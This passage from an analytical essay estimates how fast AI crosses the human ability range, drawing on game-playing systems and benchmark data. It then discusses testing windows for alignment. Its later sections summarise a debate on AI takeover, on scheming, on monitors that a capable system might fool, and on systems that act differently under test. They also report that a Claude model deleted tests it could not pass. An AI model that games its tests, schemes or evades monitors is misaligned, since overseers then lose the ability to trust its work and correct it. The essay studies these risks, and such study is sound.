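The evidence partly supports the theory. Networks made the smallest errors on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by conventional search. When the researchers varied how randomly moves were chosen, the distribution of positions and the benefit of network size changed together. But errors rose gradually as positions became rarer, while the theory predicts a sharp step between what a network has learned and what it hasn't. The researchers think the rise is gradual because positions aren't independent pieces of knowledge.

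Checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game, broke the pattern, with ratings that rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The networks hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings got higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The larger networks became better at these endings and worse at the early positions that matter more. A straight line fitted to the smaller networks would have overestimated the strength of the larger ones.

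### One training run of AlphaGo Zero

The learning curve of AlphaGo Zero seems to show a far narrower range. Silver and colleagues trained the program for about three days, over 4.9 million games of self-play. After 3 hours, it focused on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its play reflected the fundamentals of strategy. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. If the run used compute at a steady rate, going from roughly beginner level to stronger than AlphaGo Lee took a twelvefold increase in compute, or 1.1 OOMs.

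In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reads the curve more precisely and estimates that the rating rose from about 2400 at hour 15 (roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human) to about 4000 at hour 40 (somewhat above the best human). That is a gain of 1,600 points for 2.7 times the compute (0.43 OOMs), or about 3,750 points per OOM, more than seven times the slope in Hex. Assuming 100,000 to a million Go players, Greenblatt puts the gain at about 1.9 SDs of human ability, which implies about 4 SDs per OOM.

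Greenblatt gives several good reasons not to take this slope at face value. The most important is that a single run uses one network size. A large network is a poor choice for a small amount of compute, because each game uses more of it and the program can play fewer games. Early in the run, the program is therefore well below the compute frontier. Its curve is steeper than the frontier as it catches up, then flattens once the network is too small for the compute it has received. Jones's data show this pattern, with many S-shaped curves under a frontier that rises more gently. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the same shape in AlphaGo Zero, where small increases in training time gave large gains and then plateaus.

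The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, can also distort comparisons between versions from a single run. Developers usually start with a high rate and reduce it later, which often brings a quick gain in performance. A run planned to end at hour 15 would have reduced its rate before then, so the hour-15 version of a longer run understates what that much compute can achieve. AlphaGo Zero's first reduction came after 400,000 of 700,000 steps, or around hour 41 if the steps came at an even pace, so the hour-40 version hadn't benefited from it either. The learning rate therefore probably distorts Greenblatt's comparison less than the fixed network size does.

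Self-play may also have inflated the ratings, as it does in chess. When Silver and colleagues rated the finished programs, they included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

A second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and included 29 million games, so it took roughly 12 times as much compute as the first. Greenblatt notes that this larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach both 2400 and 4000. The compute at which AlphaGo Zero enters and leaves the human range therefore depends on the network size, which its developers chose before training began.

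Comparing the two finished networks gives a much lower slope. The smaller one beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, which implies a difference of at least about 600 points at the 95% confidence level. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, so the smaller network probably finished above 4,300, while the larger one reached 5,185. Twelve times the compute therefore gained at most about 850 points, or 800 per OOM. This figure is rough because the match and the rating tournament used different time limits and both networks were well above the human range. It is about a fifth of the slope within the first run and not far from the 500 to 600 points in Hex.

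Neither run shows the greatest playing strength achievable with its compute. If the rule for network size from Connect Four and Pentago also holds for Go, which Neumann and Gros say is uncertain, AlphaGo Zero's networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. The long, nearly flat ends of their learning curves also suggest that they were too small. Measuring how steeply strength rises with compute in Go would require many runs with networks of different sizes, as in Hex.

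Greenblatt gives a range of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM for AlphaGo Zero and thinks it might be closer to 1 without search. He doesn't rely on the figure of 4, and he points out that actual progress through the human range in Go was slower than that figure would imply.

### Ten stones

A commenter on the forum post *inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* estimated how much people would differ in Go strength if everyone had trained. Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player places on the board before the game to make it even. The commenter guessed that the median person could become a fairly strong amateur with extensive practice, which would leave about 10 stones between an unusually bad player and the best. The commenter also thought that, around AlphaZero's size and strength, doubling the size of the network is worth about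 one stone. Ten stones would then correspond to ten doublings, which increase network size by a factor of about 1,000, or 3 OOMs.

The width in training compute depends on how much longer a larger network trains:

| Assumption | Compute grows with | Width of the trained range |
|---|---|---|
| All networks train on the same number of games | network size | 3 OOMs |
| Training follows the rule from Connect Four and Pentago | size to the power of 1.6 | 4.8 OOMs |
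| The number of games grows in step with network size | the square of size | 6 OOMs |

The middle row is the most reasonable choice because it comes from systems of the same type, though on smaller games. By the same rule, doubling network size adds about 105 points, so ten stones would be worth a little over 1,000 points. At the Hex slope, gaining that many points would take only about 2 OOMs.

These widths are much larger than the 0.43 OOMs in Greenblatt's reading, but they also cover a wider range of players. If an unusually bad player is 2 SDs below the median and the best is 4.3 to 4.8 SDs above it, as in a field of 100,000 to a million players, the commenter's range covers about 6.5 SDs. That implies between 1.1 and 2.2 SDs per OOM, which is a quarter to a half of the rate in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

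Both of the commenter's inputs are guesses. A doubling of compute may also add more strength for weaker players, as it does in chess, which would make the range narrower. Even so, the trained range is the relevant one for the testing window.

### Why Go programs crossed the last part so quickly

The commenter was replying to someone puzzled that Go programs had played at amateur level for decades before one project passed all the professionals within months. If general AI followed the same course, it would compete with average people for years before a new project suddenly overtook everyone, and the questioner felt that couldn't be right.

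In *inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, the commenter attributes the sudden finish mostly to rapid growth in research and development. If a field has a program at the level of a median human and then greatly increases its effort, the program may well match the best human within a year. The commenter doesn't expect this for general AI, because investment will already be high by the time AI approaches the level of an average person, leaving less room for a sudden increase.

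The ratings fit this account. DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at about 1900 and the first published AlphaGo at about 3100. At the historical pace of 84 points per year, that 1,200-point gain would have taken about 14 years. This first version ran on 176 graphics processors when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015. By January 2017, AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, was rated another 1,700 points higher.

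But hardware can't be the whole explanation. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 while running on 4 of Google's specialized AI chips, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48. Silver and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the design of the network. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the network that proposed moves with the one that judged positions added about 600 more. If strength rose with training compute at the rates measured in small games, getting the same gain from compute alone would take between 2.4 and 5.5 OOMs more of it.

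The commenter's explanation still holds if "research and development" includes the researchers who found these improvements. It is less convincing as a reason to expect general AI to cross the human range slowly. High investment limits how much faster spending can grow, but it doesn't rule out a single better design worth several orders of magnitude of compute.

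## How fast do general-purpose models cross the range, and how does compute convert into years?

AlphaZero-type systems each master one game. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, answer exam questions, write software and summarise contracts, and no single rating covers all these tasks. How long these models take to cross the human range depends on how much ability they gain from each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and how many OOMs developers add per year.

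### What ten times more effective compute buys

In a June 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposes two models of what a developer gets from one more OOM. In the SD model, an AI system gains about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a profession. In the rank model, its rank improves twentyfold, so a system as good as the 2,000th-best software engineer becomes as good as the 100th best. Greenblatt applies the rank model only to roughly the top quarter of people.

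In both models, the same OOM also provides three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times faster. A better algorithm can make a system cheaper, faster or more capable, and Greenblatt assumes that developers will want some of each. A developer who used the whole OOM to increase ability would probably gain somewhat more than 1.2 SDs.

On the rank model, each OOM cuts the number of people ahead of the system by a factor of 20. On the SD model, the factor grows from about four for the first 1.2 SDs above the median to 200 between 3.6 and 4.8 SDs.

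Greenblatt bases his figure mostly on comparisons between OpenAI models. He began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that many people take. He converted each model's percentile among human candidates into standard deviations on a bell curve (the 50th percentile is 0, the 84th is 1 and the 98th is 2), then took the difference between the two models.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in SDs |
|---|---|
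| SAT (college admission), reading and mathematics | 0.5 |
| GRE (graduate school admission), quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (advanced school mathematics) | 1.9 |

The five gains average 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more. He infers this from rough estimates of training compute and from the prices OpenAI charged. The average gain is therefore 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. The rate varies much more between single exams, and is almost four times as high for calculus as for the SAT. The GRE verbal figure may be too low, because GPT-4 was close to the maximum score.

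Greenblatt also looked at how three reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, did on Codeforces programming contests and on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. Each model did about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar factor is plausible between o1-preview and o1. These factors again give about 1 SD per OOM.

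This OOM covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If this stage first used a tenth as much compute as the rest of training, multiplying it by ten would raise total compute from 1.1 units to 2, or by 0.26 OOMs. The gain per OOM of total compute would then be nearly 4 SDs. Counting reinforcement learning alone makes sense if it produced nearly all of the improvement, but then the figure mainly describes skills that developers can train this way, such as solving contest problems whose answers a computer can check.

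Neither comparison measures ability within a profession. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs among exam candidates with SDs among professionals, though he doesn't think this matters much next to the other errors. If professionals differ less from each other than exam candidates do, a gain of 1 SD on an exam corresponds to more than 1 SD among professionals. But exams use short written questions, which suit language models unusually well, so the gain at a whole job may be smaller.

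The higher estimates from brain size and AlphaGo Zero raise Greenblatt's best guess slightly above 1 SD per OOM, to 1.2. He warns that this figure sounds more precise than it is and that the error bars are huge.

### From OOMs to years

In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the range from median to best is 5 ÷ 1.2 = 4.2 OOMs wide. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold per year, which is also 1.2 OOMs. At that rate, crossing the range takes 4.2 ÷ 1.2 = 3.5 years.

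He expects much faster growth once AI systems do AI research with almost no human help. His median forecast for the first year after that point is 6 OOMs, about five years of progress at the current rate. At that pace, 4.2 OOMs would take about eight months.

The next table shows the same calculation with both models and with higher starting points. Where it gives a range of times, the shorter time comes from the SD model.

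| Starting point in a profession of two million | Width, SD model | Width, rank model | Time at 1.2 OOMs per year | Time at 6 OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.2 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs | 3.5 to 3.8 years | 8 to 9 months |
| 1,000th best | 1.4 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs | 1.2 to 1.9 years | 3 to 5 months |
| 100th best | 0.9 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | 0.8 to 1.3 years | 2 to 3 months |

The two models give nearly the same time for crossing the whole range but different times for the last part. Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall, partly because it fits the contest results better. But he thinks the rank model may be more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AI has historically crossed that part of the range more slowly than the SD model implies. If he is right, going from the 1,000th-best professional to the best would take closer to two years than one at the current pace.

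The eight-month figure applies to professions in which AI is still at the median when the acceleration starts. Greenblatt guesses that when AI systems can take over AI research, each copy will be about as good as the 10th-best human AI researcher and, after some time to adapt, about as good as the 100th-best human in similar professions. If so, AI will already have crossed most of the range in those fields at the slower pace, and only the two or three months in the bottom row will remain.

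All of these times depend on how many SDs are gained per OOM. The 3.5 years would rise to 5.2 years at 0.8 SDs per OOM, the low end of the average from the exams, and fall to 2.1 years at 2 SDs per OOM, the low end of Greenblatt's ranges for brains and AlphaGo Zero.

A forecast made by a different method gives a similar answer. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the *AI 2027* scenario of AI development, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long human researchers would need to get from a system that matches the median researcher at a leading AI company to one that outperforms the best. They assumed no increase in training compute and no help from AI. Their median estimate was five years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

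Greenblatt places the median employee of such a company about 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and its few best researchers about 4.5 SDs above it. His SD model puts this 3 SD gap at 2.5 OOMs. If better software triples effective compute each year and training compute stays fixed, progress is about 0.5 OOMs per year and the gap takes five years to cross. The match is partly luck, because the interval is very wide and Kokotajlo and Lifland also require the stronger system to work 30 times faster than the best human, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has researchers. They acknowledge relying heavily on intuition, and they replaced their model in December 2025.

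Their forecast time also becomes much shorter once AI helps with the research. They assume that a system able to do all of a top researcher's coding would make algorithmic progress five times faster, and that one able to do the whole job would make it 25 times faster. In their simulation, the median time from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher is then 0.3 years, compared with about four years if humans do the research alone.

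### How fast effective compute is growing

Greenblatt's figure of fifteenfold growth per year combines more training compute with better software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold (0.7 OOMs) per year since 2020. Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of four to six times. Dividing fifteen by five leaves a factor of about three per year for software.

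That was a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, in its 2026 version, cites three similar ones. Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 per year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a factor of about four, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about three.

A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, written in a personal capacity, now gives a higher best guess of ten times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one is meant to include post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text, such as reinforcement learning. The table combines these figures with fivefold growth in training compute.

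| Software improvement per year | Effective compute per year | Time to cross 4.2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end) | 1.0 OOM | 4.2 years |
| 3 times (implied by Greenblatt's rate) | 1.2 OOMs | 3.5 years |
| 10 times (best guess) | 1.7 OOMs | 2.5 years |
| 50 times (high end) | 2.4 OOMs | 1.7 years |

A higher estimate of software progress does not by itself shorten the crossing from 3.5 years to 2.5, because the models' observed rate of improvement stays the same. Suppose that a year of progress brought 1.4 SDs of ability. If that year contained 1.2 OOMs, each OOM was worth 1.2 SDs. If it contained 1.7 OOMs, each was worth only about 0.85 SDs, so the range from median to best is 5.9 OOMs wide and still takes 3.5 years to cross. The correction matters less for the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, where most of the difference in effective compute came from the larger training run. A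 rate of progress from one source can be combined with SDs per OOM from another only if both assume the same pace of software improvement.

Software progress also depends partly on the growth of training compute. The Epoch AI post describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who adopted the transformer and kept enlarging training runs would therefore have seen efficiency rise each year without inventing anything new. If training runs stopped growing, that part of software progress would stop too. The post attributes much of the rest to better training data, and notes that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

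Growth in training compute may slow for two reasons. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading companies have also been increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown, which Epoch AI says will become harder once they use a larger share of that total. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold per year, or 0.4 OOMs. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate while software kept improving threefold per year, effective compute would grow by 0.9 OOMs per year and the crossing would take nearly five years.

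### What test scores show about the width

We can compare these forecasts with results on tests that people have also taken. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to at least matching it in one to two years.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. When researchers built it in late 2023, experts who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. The best model scored 39%. Within about a year, reasoning models had passed the experts. That year covers only the upper part of the range, because guessing on the four-option questions gives 25% and the 2023 model was already well above that.

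At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem's worth of points. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems computed for days. In 2025, a single system worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. The scores don't reflect most of the improvement because they leave out the help and test-time compute that each result required.

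A percentage can also make the human range look narrower than it is. We can see why with Elo's formula if we treat each question as an opponent with a fixed rating and each correct answer as a win. A chess program that plays only opponents rated 1500 scores 10% when its own rating is 1118 and 90% when its rating is 1882. Its score has covered most of the scale, but its rating has risen by only about 760 points, a little over a third of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen's record. At the historical rate of 43 points per year, that gain would have taken 18 years, while crossing the whole range took 49.

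A test whose questions are all about equally hard covers a narrow part of the range of human ability, so AI will seem to cross it suddenly. Scores rise more slowly on a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions, because it covers more of the range. Two tests of the same skill can give quite different crossing times just because one has a wider spread of difficulty.

An average human score also doesn't show how much people differ. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. If all the puzzles were equally hard, those scores would be about 600 Elo points apart. But an average of 62% could come from people who all score about 62%, or from some who score 30% and others who score 95%. In the second case, AI would pass many people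 long before it reached the average, and would still be far below the high scorers when it did.

Scores on the next version of the test rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9%, 37 percentage points higher, with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

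The human results for *ARC-AGI-3* come from 486 members of the public who weren't selected for any special skill. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, or about seven per environment, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. These results are good evidence of what an unpractised person can do, but they can't show the top of the trained range, because nobody has spent years practising these environments as professionals practise chess. A model that matches these people has reached some point in the population range, but we can't tell how far above that point a human champion would be.

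### Uneven profiles

The SD and rank models treat ability at a profession as a single quantity, which suits people better than AI. Greenblatt expects that by the time AI systems compete with the top experts in a profession, they may be radically superhuman at some of its subtasks.

Whether AI agents outperform human experts can depend on how much time both have. RE-Bench gives them the same research-engineering problems. In results that Margondai and colleagues take from a 2025 report, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but the example shows why a single date for when AI passed human experts at research engineering would be misleading.

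The required reliability also matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human needs. An analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that this length falls to about a quarter if the system has to succeed 80% of the time. AI therefore needs two more doublings to complete tasks of a given length with 80% reliability. That would take about 14 months at the pace METR measured from 2019, which was one doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would shorten the delay to about six months. Many jobs require far more than 80% reliability, and the delay for those is harder to estimate.

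Results on broad tests of professional work are mixed too. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals from 44 occupations compared the work of models and human experts without knowing which was which. They judged the best model of 2025 at least as good as the human in just under half of the tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of general capability. The gap is even wider in physical work, where Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

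AI takes longer to cross the range of a whole profession than the range of any one skill because it progresses unevenly across skills, as in Alexander's theory of sub-abilities. Suppose a job requires several skills, the median and best professionals are 4.2 OOMs apart in each, and AI reaches the median in the last skill 3 OOMs after it reached the median in the first. At 1.2 OOMs per year, AI crosses each range in 3.5 years, but it takes six years to go from matching the median professional in one skill to beating the best professional in every skill. It is between the median and the best professional in all the skills at once for only about one of those six years.

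The date that matters depends on how the AI will be used. An employer who can split up the job may start using AI near the beginning of the six years, while one who needs a single worker to do everything has to wait. Comparisons with exams are likely to give early dates, because exams test skills that language models acquire relatively early.

### The same width in decades or in months

If the range from median to best professional is 4.2 OOMs wide, the time AI takes to cross it still depends on what is driving progress. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, while the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5 times per year. Multiplied together, these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

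| What grows | OOMs per year | Time to cross 4.2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by chess programs over the decades | 0.14 | 30 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, with a fixed budget | 0.17 | 25 years |
| Chip performance and budgets | 0.7 | 6 years |
| Chip performance, budgets and software (3 times per year) | 1.2 | 3.5 years |
| Greenblatt's forecast for the first year of automated AI research | 6 | 8 months |

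With a fixed budget and fixed software, crossing the range would take decades, much as it did in chess. Rising budgets account for most of the difference between 25 years and six.

A sudden increase in investment can shorten the time further. A developer that spends 100 times as much on its next training run gains 2 OOMs at once, almost half of the width. A similar jump in spending helped Go programs pass the professionals so quickly, but it would be hard to repeat with general-purpose models. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Another ninetyfold increase would bring the total to about $3.7 trillion per year, several times Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1 trillion for the world's annual capital spending on AI.

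Better algorithms don't face the same limit. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models that don't reason at length before they answer. One new method can therefore change the pace for the whole field, and researchers at any company can copy it without building a larger data center.

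The forecast of eight months requires much more than one such method. Greenblatt's median estimate is 6 OOMs of progress in the first year of automated AI research, while the Epoch AI post gives only about a 15% chance to 5 OOMs of software progress in a year. The post's main reason for doubt is that many improvements help only in larger training runs, which take time to build. If automation only tripled the pace of software progress, from 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs per year, and training compute kept growing at 0.7 OOMs per year, AI would take about two years to cross the same range.

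## Does a narrow range leave only a short time to test alignment on human-level systems?

On the estimates for general-purpose models, AI would need between eight months and about five years to go from matching the median professional to beating the best. The last step of the narrow-range argument infers a short testing window from a short crossing. This follows only if four other things are true:

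1. Progress doesn't slow down near human level.
2. The abilities that matter for safety arrive at about the same time.
3. Only roughly human-level systems give informative tests.
4. Developers don't pause.

### Slowdowns, uneven abilities and weaker systems

There is little sign that machines slow down just because they have reached human level. Chess programs kept improving at much the same pace after they passed the human record. Shortages of money or chips could slow general-purpose models at any level, and AI's help with AI research could speed them up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown and gave the pace of progress since about that summer as one of two reasons. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. He is describing his own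 industry, but faster progress does seem to be the bigger risk to the time available for testing.

The premise that abilities arrive together is much weaker, because AI progresses unevenly across skills. The skills that matter most for safety are doing useful alignment research, deceiving the system's overseers, and seizing control from them. The testing window is most valuable if the research ability comes first, which isn't guaranteed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human guidance. Yet a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Uneven progress may lengthen the period when AI is human-level at some important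 skill, but systems may already be dangerous for part of that period.

The length of the testing window depends most on whether only human-level systems give informative tests. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, useful testing began years ago, and crossing the human range quickly removes only part of the testing time. If the only informative test is on a system that could overpower everyone, even a long window doesn't help, because nobody could safely run the test. The width of the human range matters most if human-level systems show problems that weaker ones don't and people can still survive the failures.

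### What years of near-human AI would change

The 2025 dispute under *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began with how fast AI crossed the human range in Go and other tasks, and soon turned to whether that speed matters. A defender of the essay had proposed the milder wording that people usually can't compete within a handful of years after AI becomes competitive with professionals. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, replied that this wording substantially complicates the argument for expecting an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

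His reason was that vastly superhuman AI would then arrive in a world that had already lived for several years with AI about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security. He thought those years would allow people to:

- see plainly that AI is a huge deal, as if a fire alarm had gone off;
- study when serious misalignment appears, and try out fixes, even crude ones;
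- have the systems do large amounts of research, including research on alignment;
- give them jobs that would be too dangerous to entrust to a superintelligence, such as guarding against one.

Shlegeris added that near-human systems might themselves be misaligned, though people could probably control them. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

The essay's defender accepted that this was a bad point to exaggerate, because it is the one on which MIRI differs most from its closest allies. The defender also agreed that gradual progress would give research on controlling AI a better chance, but doubted that anyone would make the necessary breakthroughs in time. They asked whether three years with near-human systems would change the conclusion. A participant on Shlegeris's side answered that three years would make a takeover about three times less likely.

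A contributor to the essay thought that people who plan to make the most of the window are too confident about what it will look like. The contributor thought each rescue they hope for was unlikely to work, and that the rescues were likely to fail together. This objection has some merit, because several items on Shlegeris's list depend on near-human AI being both useful and honest, and would all fail if it were neither.

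One participant answered the contributor by breaking the optimistic case into parts. They gave about a 60% chance that AI systems don't scheme (pretend to share their developers' aims while working against them) until somewhat after they outperform the top human experts at nearly everything. They gave about a 35% chance that scheming starts this late and people also have enough time to hand alignment work over to AI successfully. Together, these estimates imply about a 58% chance that the handover works if scheming comes late. By these guesses, the forecast depends about as much on when scheming starts as on what people do with the time.

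Shlegeris said his complaint didn't depend on the window being long enough. Even if two years of near-human AI were very unlikely to save anyone, he thought an argument that leaves those years out is missing a step, since many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI about whether two years would be enough. The contributor thought it would waste space in a short introduction to explain the distinction and then say that both cases probably end the same way. Shlegeris seems right about the argument, because readers can't judge whether both cases end the same way if the essay describes only one.

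### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky then joined the discussion and denied that gradual progress removes the main difficulty. He argued that developers can observe and correct failures while AI systems are too weak to take over, but that a failure may leave nobody to correct it once the systems are strong enough. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time people depend on a system that could take over, even though all the earlier evidence comes from systems that couldn't. He compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Experience with a baby dragon has to carry over to one that can defeat the army, whether it grows up in a day or a decade, and raising a hundred dragons instead of one doesn't help.

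The forum post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes a similar argument with a historical example. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It had no brakes, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Seventy years of experience with stationary pumps hadn't shown anyone the need for brakes. An engineer can add brakes after a crash, but nobody could make a similar fix after losing control of a superintelligence. The post concludes that people could die even if alignment is fairly easy. It gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods developed on weaker systems carry over.

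A commenter objected that AI development is more continuous than the step from pump to vehicle. If current approaches work, a superintelligence will look like a larger version of earlier systems, and developers will have trained many of those. New problems can appear at any point in a continuous process, but that doesn't make them likely at the point that matters. I think the objection is fair, but a smaller worry remains, because the options open to a system can change suddenly even if the system itself changes gradually.

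Shlegeris made much the same objection to the dragon argument. He agreed that no plan avoids all risk, but said Yudkowsky was making the stronger claim that methods tested on weaker systems will *probably* fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone arguing that this case is different has to say what changes between the safe situation and the dangerous one.

In Shlegeris's view, Yudkowsky failed to distinguish the level of ability at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If plotting starts well after AI is better than people at everything, people will have highly capable helpers that aren't plotting. If it starts well before AI could win, researchers can catch weak systems plotting, change the training and see whether the plotting stops. People get neither benefit only if the two levels are close together. Faster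 progress shortens the time between them, which makes this bad case more likely. Shlegeris called these arguments plausible rather than robust.

Yudkowsky answered with an example in which two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over. Developers notice earlier signs of twelve of them, and foresee and test for another six. The remaining six are surprises, and if they cause a third of the developers' solutions to fail, everyone dies. Another participant disagreed that this many failures would kill everyone, because good safeguards back each other up. If several monitors watch a system and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, the system has to get past all of them.

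The chance of success depends heavily on how many safeguards have to work and whether they fail independently. Suppose there are three safeguards that fail independently, each with a two-thirds chance of working despite unexpected problems. If all three have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or 30%. If one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)³, or 96%. But a superhuman system that can fool one monitor may well be able to fool the others for the same reason, which would lower the 96% toward 67%.

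A participant who sided with Yudkowsky explained better why the tests might mislead. Many satellites work on the first try even though engineers can't fully reproduce space on the ground. But a very capable AI system will know whether it has a real chance to take over, so testing it is like testing a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one after launch. Researchers could fake such chances to see what the system does, but the participant doubted they could make the fakes convincing enough. Shlegeris replied that researchers can also run these tests on weaker systems, which are easier to fool, and use them to improve their methods.

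He conceded that if developers keep giving AI systems more power, they would be foolish to assume that systems which have behaved well so far will keep doing so once they have a real chance to take over. Whether developers notice a system acting against them is closely tied to whether it would succeed. He therefore aims to become confident, before systems have that chance, that they aren't acting against anyone.

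Yudkowsky conceded only that, if a couple of extra years would be enough for a solution, society might be able to gain them through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. He didn't expect society to use the years well. He pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet model was already deleting tests it couldn't pass instead of fixing its code, and that nobody had stopped development over it. Shlegeris answered that whether gradual progress would help is a separate question from how people will behave.

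Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had earlier agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but he thought people could learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. If Christiano is right, a longer window would give people more evidence before the critical attempt, though alignment would still have to work the first time.

Shlegeris also said how far he would trust that evidence in the case of reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score its work. If researchers had developed good methods against it, and those methods had kept working until AI could basically replace AI researchers, he thought the methods would be pretty likely to work for one more order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, provided the researchers were thoughtful. One OOM takes ten months at the current rate of 1.2 OOMs per year,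 but would take two months at the 6 OOMs that Greenblatt forecasts for the first year of automated AI research.

Even a good testing window may not be enough in the long run. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* grants that experiments on near-human AI will be reasonably informative and that people will keep some control of superhuman systems for a while. It still guesses that most humans will die within 10 to 80 years unless someone fully solves alignment early on. It argues that AI systems will copy themselves and evolve, that those keenest to acquire resources will come to own most of the resources, and that ordinary humans will eventually lose out. A commenter doubted that anyone can plan so far ahead, comparing it to foreseeing the consequences of industry from the first steam engines in 1712. The post admits to great uncertainty, but it usefully suggests that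 learning to control near-human systems may be much easier than solving alignment for everything that comes after them.

### Using AI to align its successors

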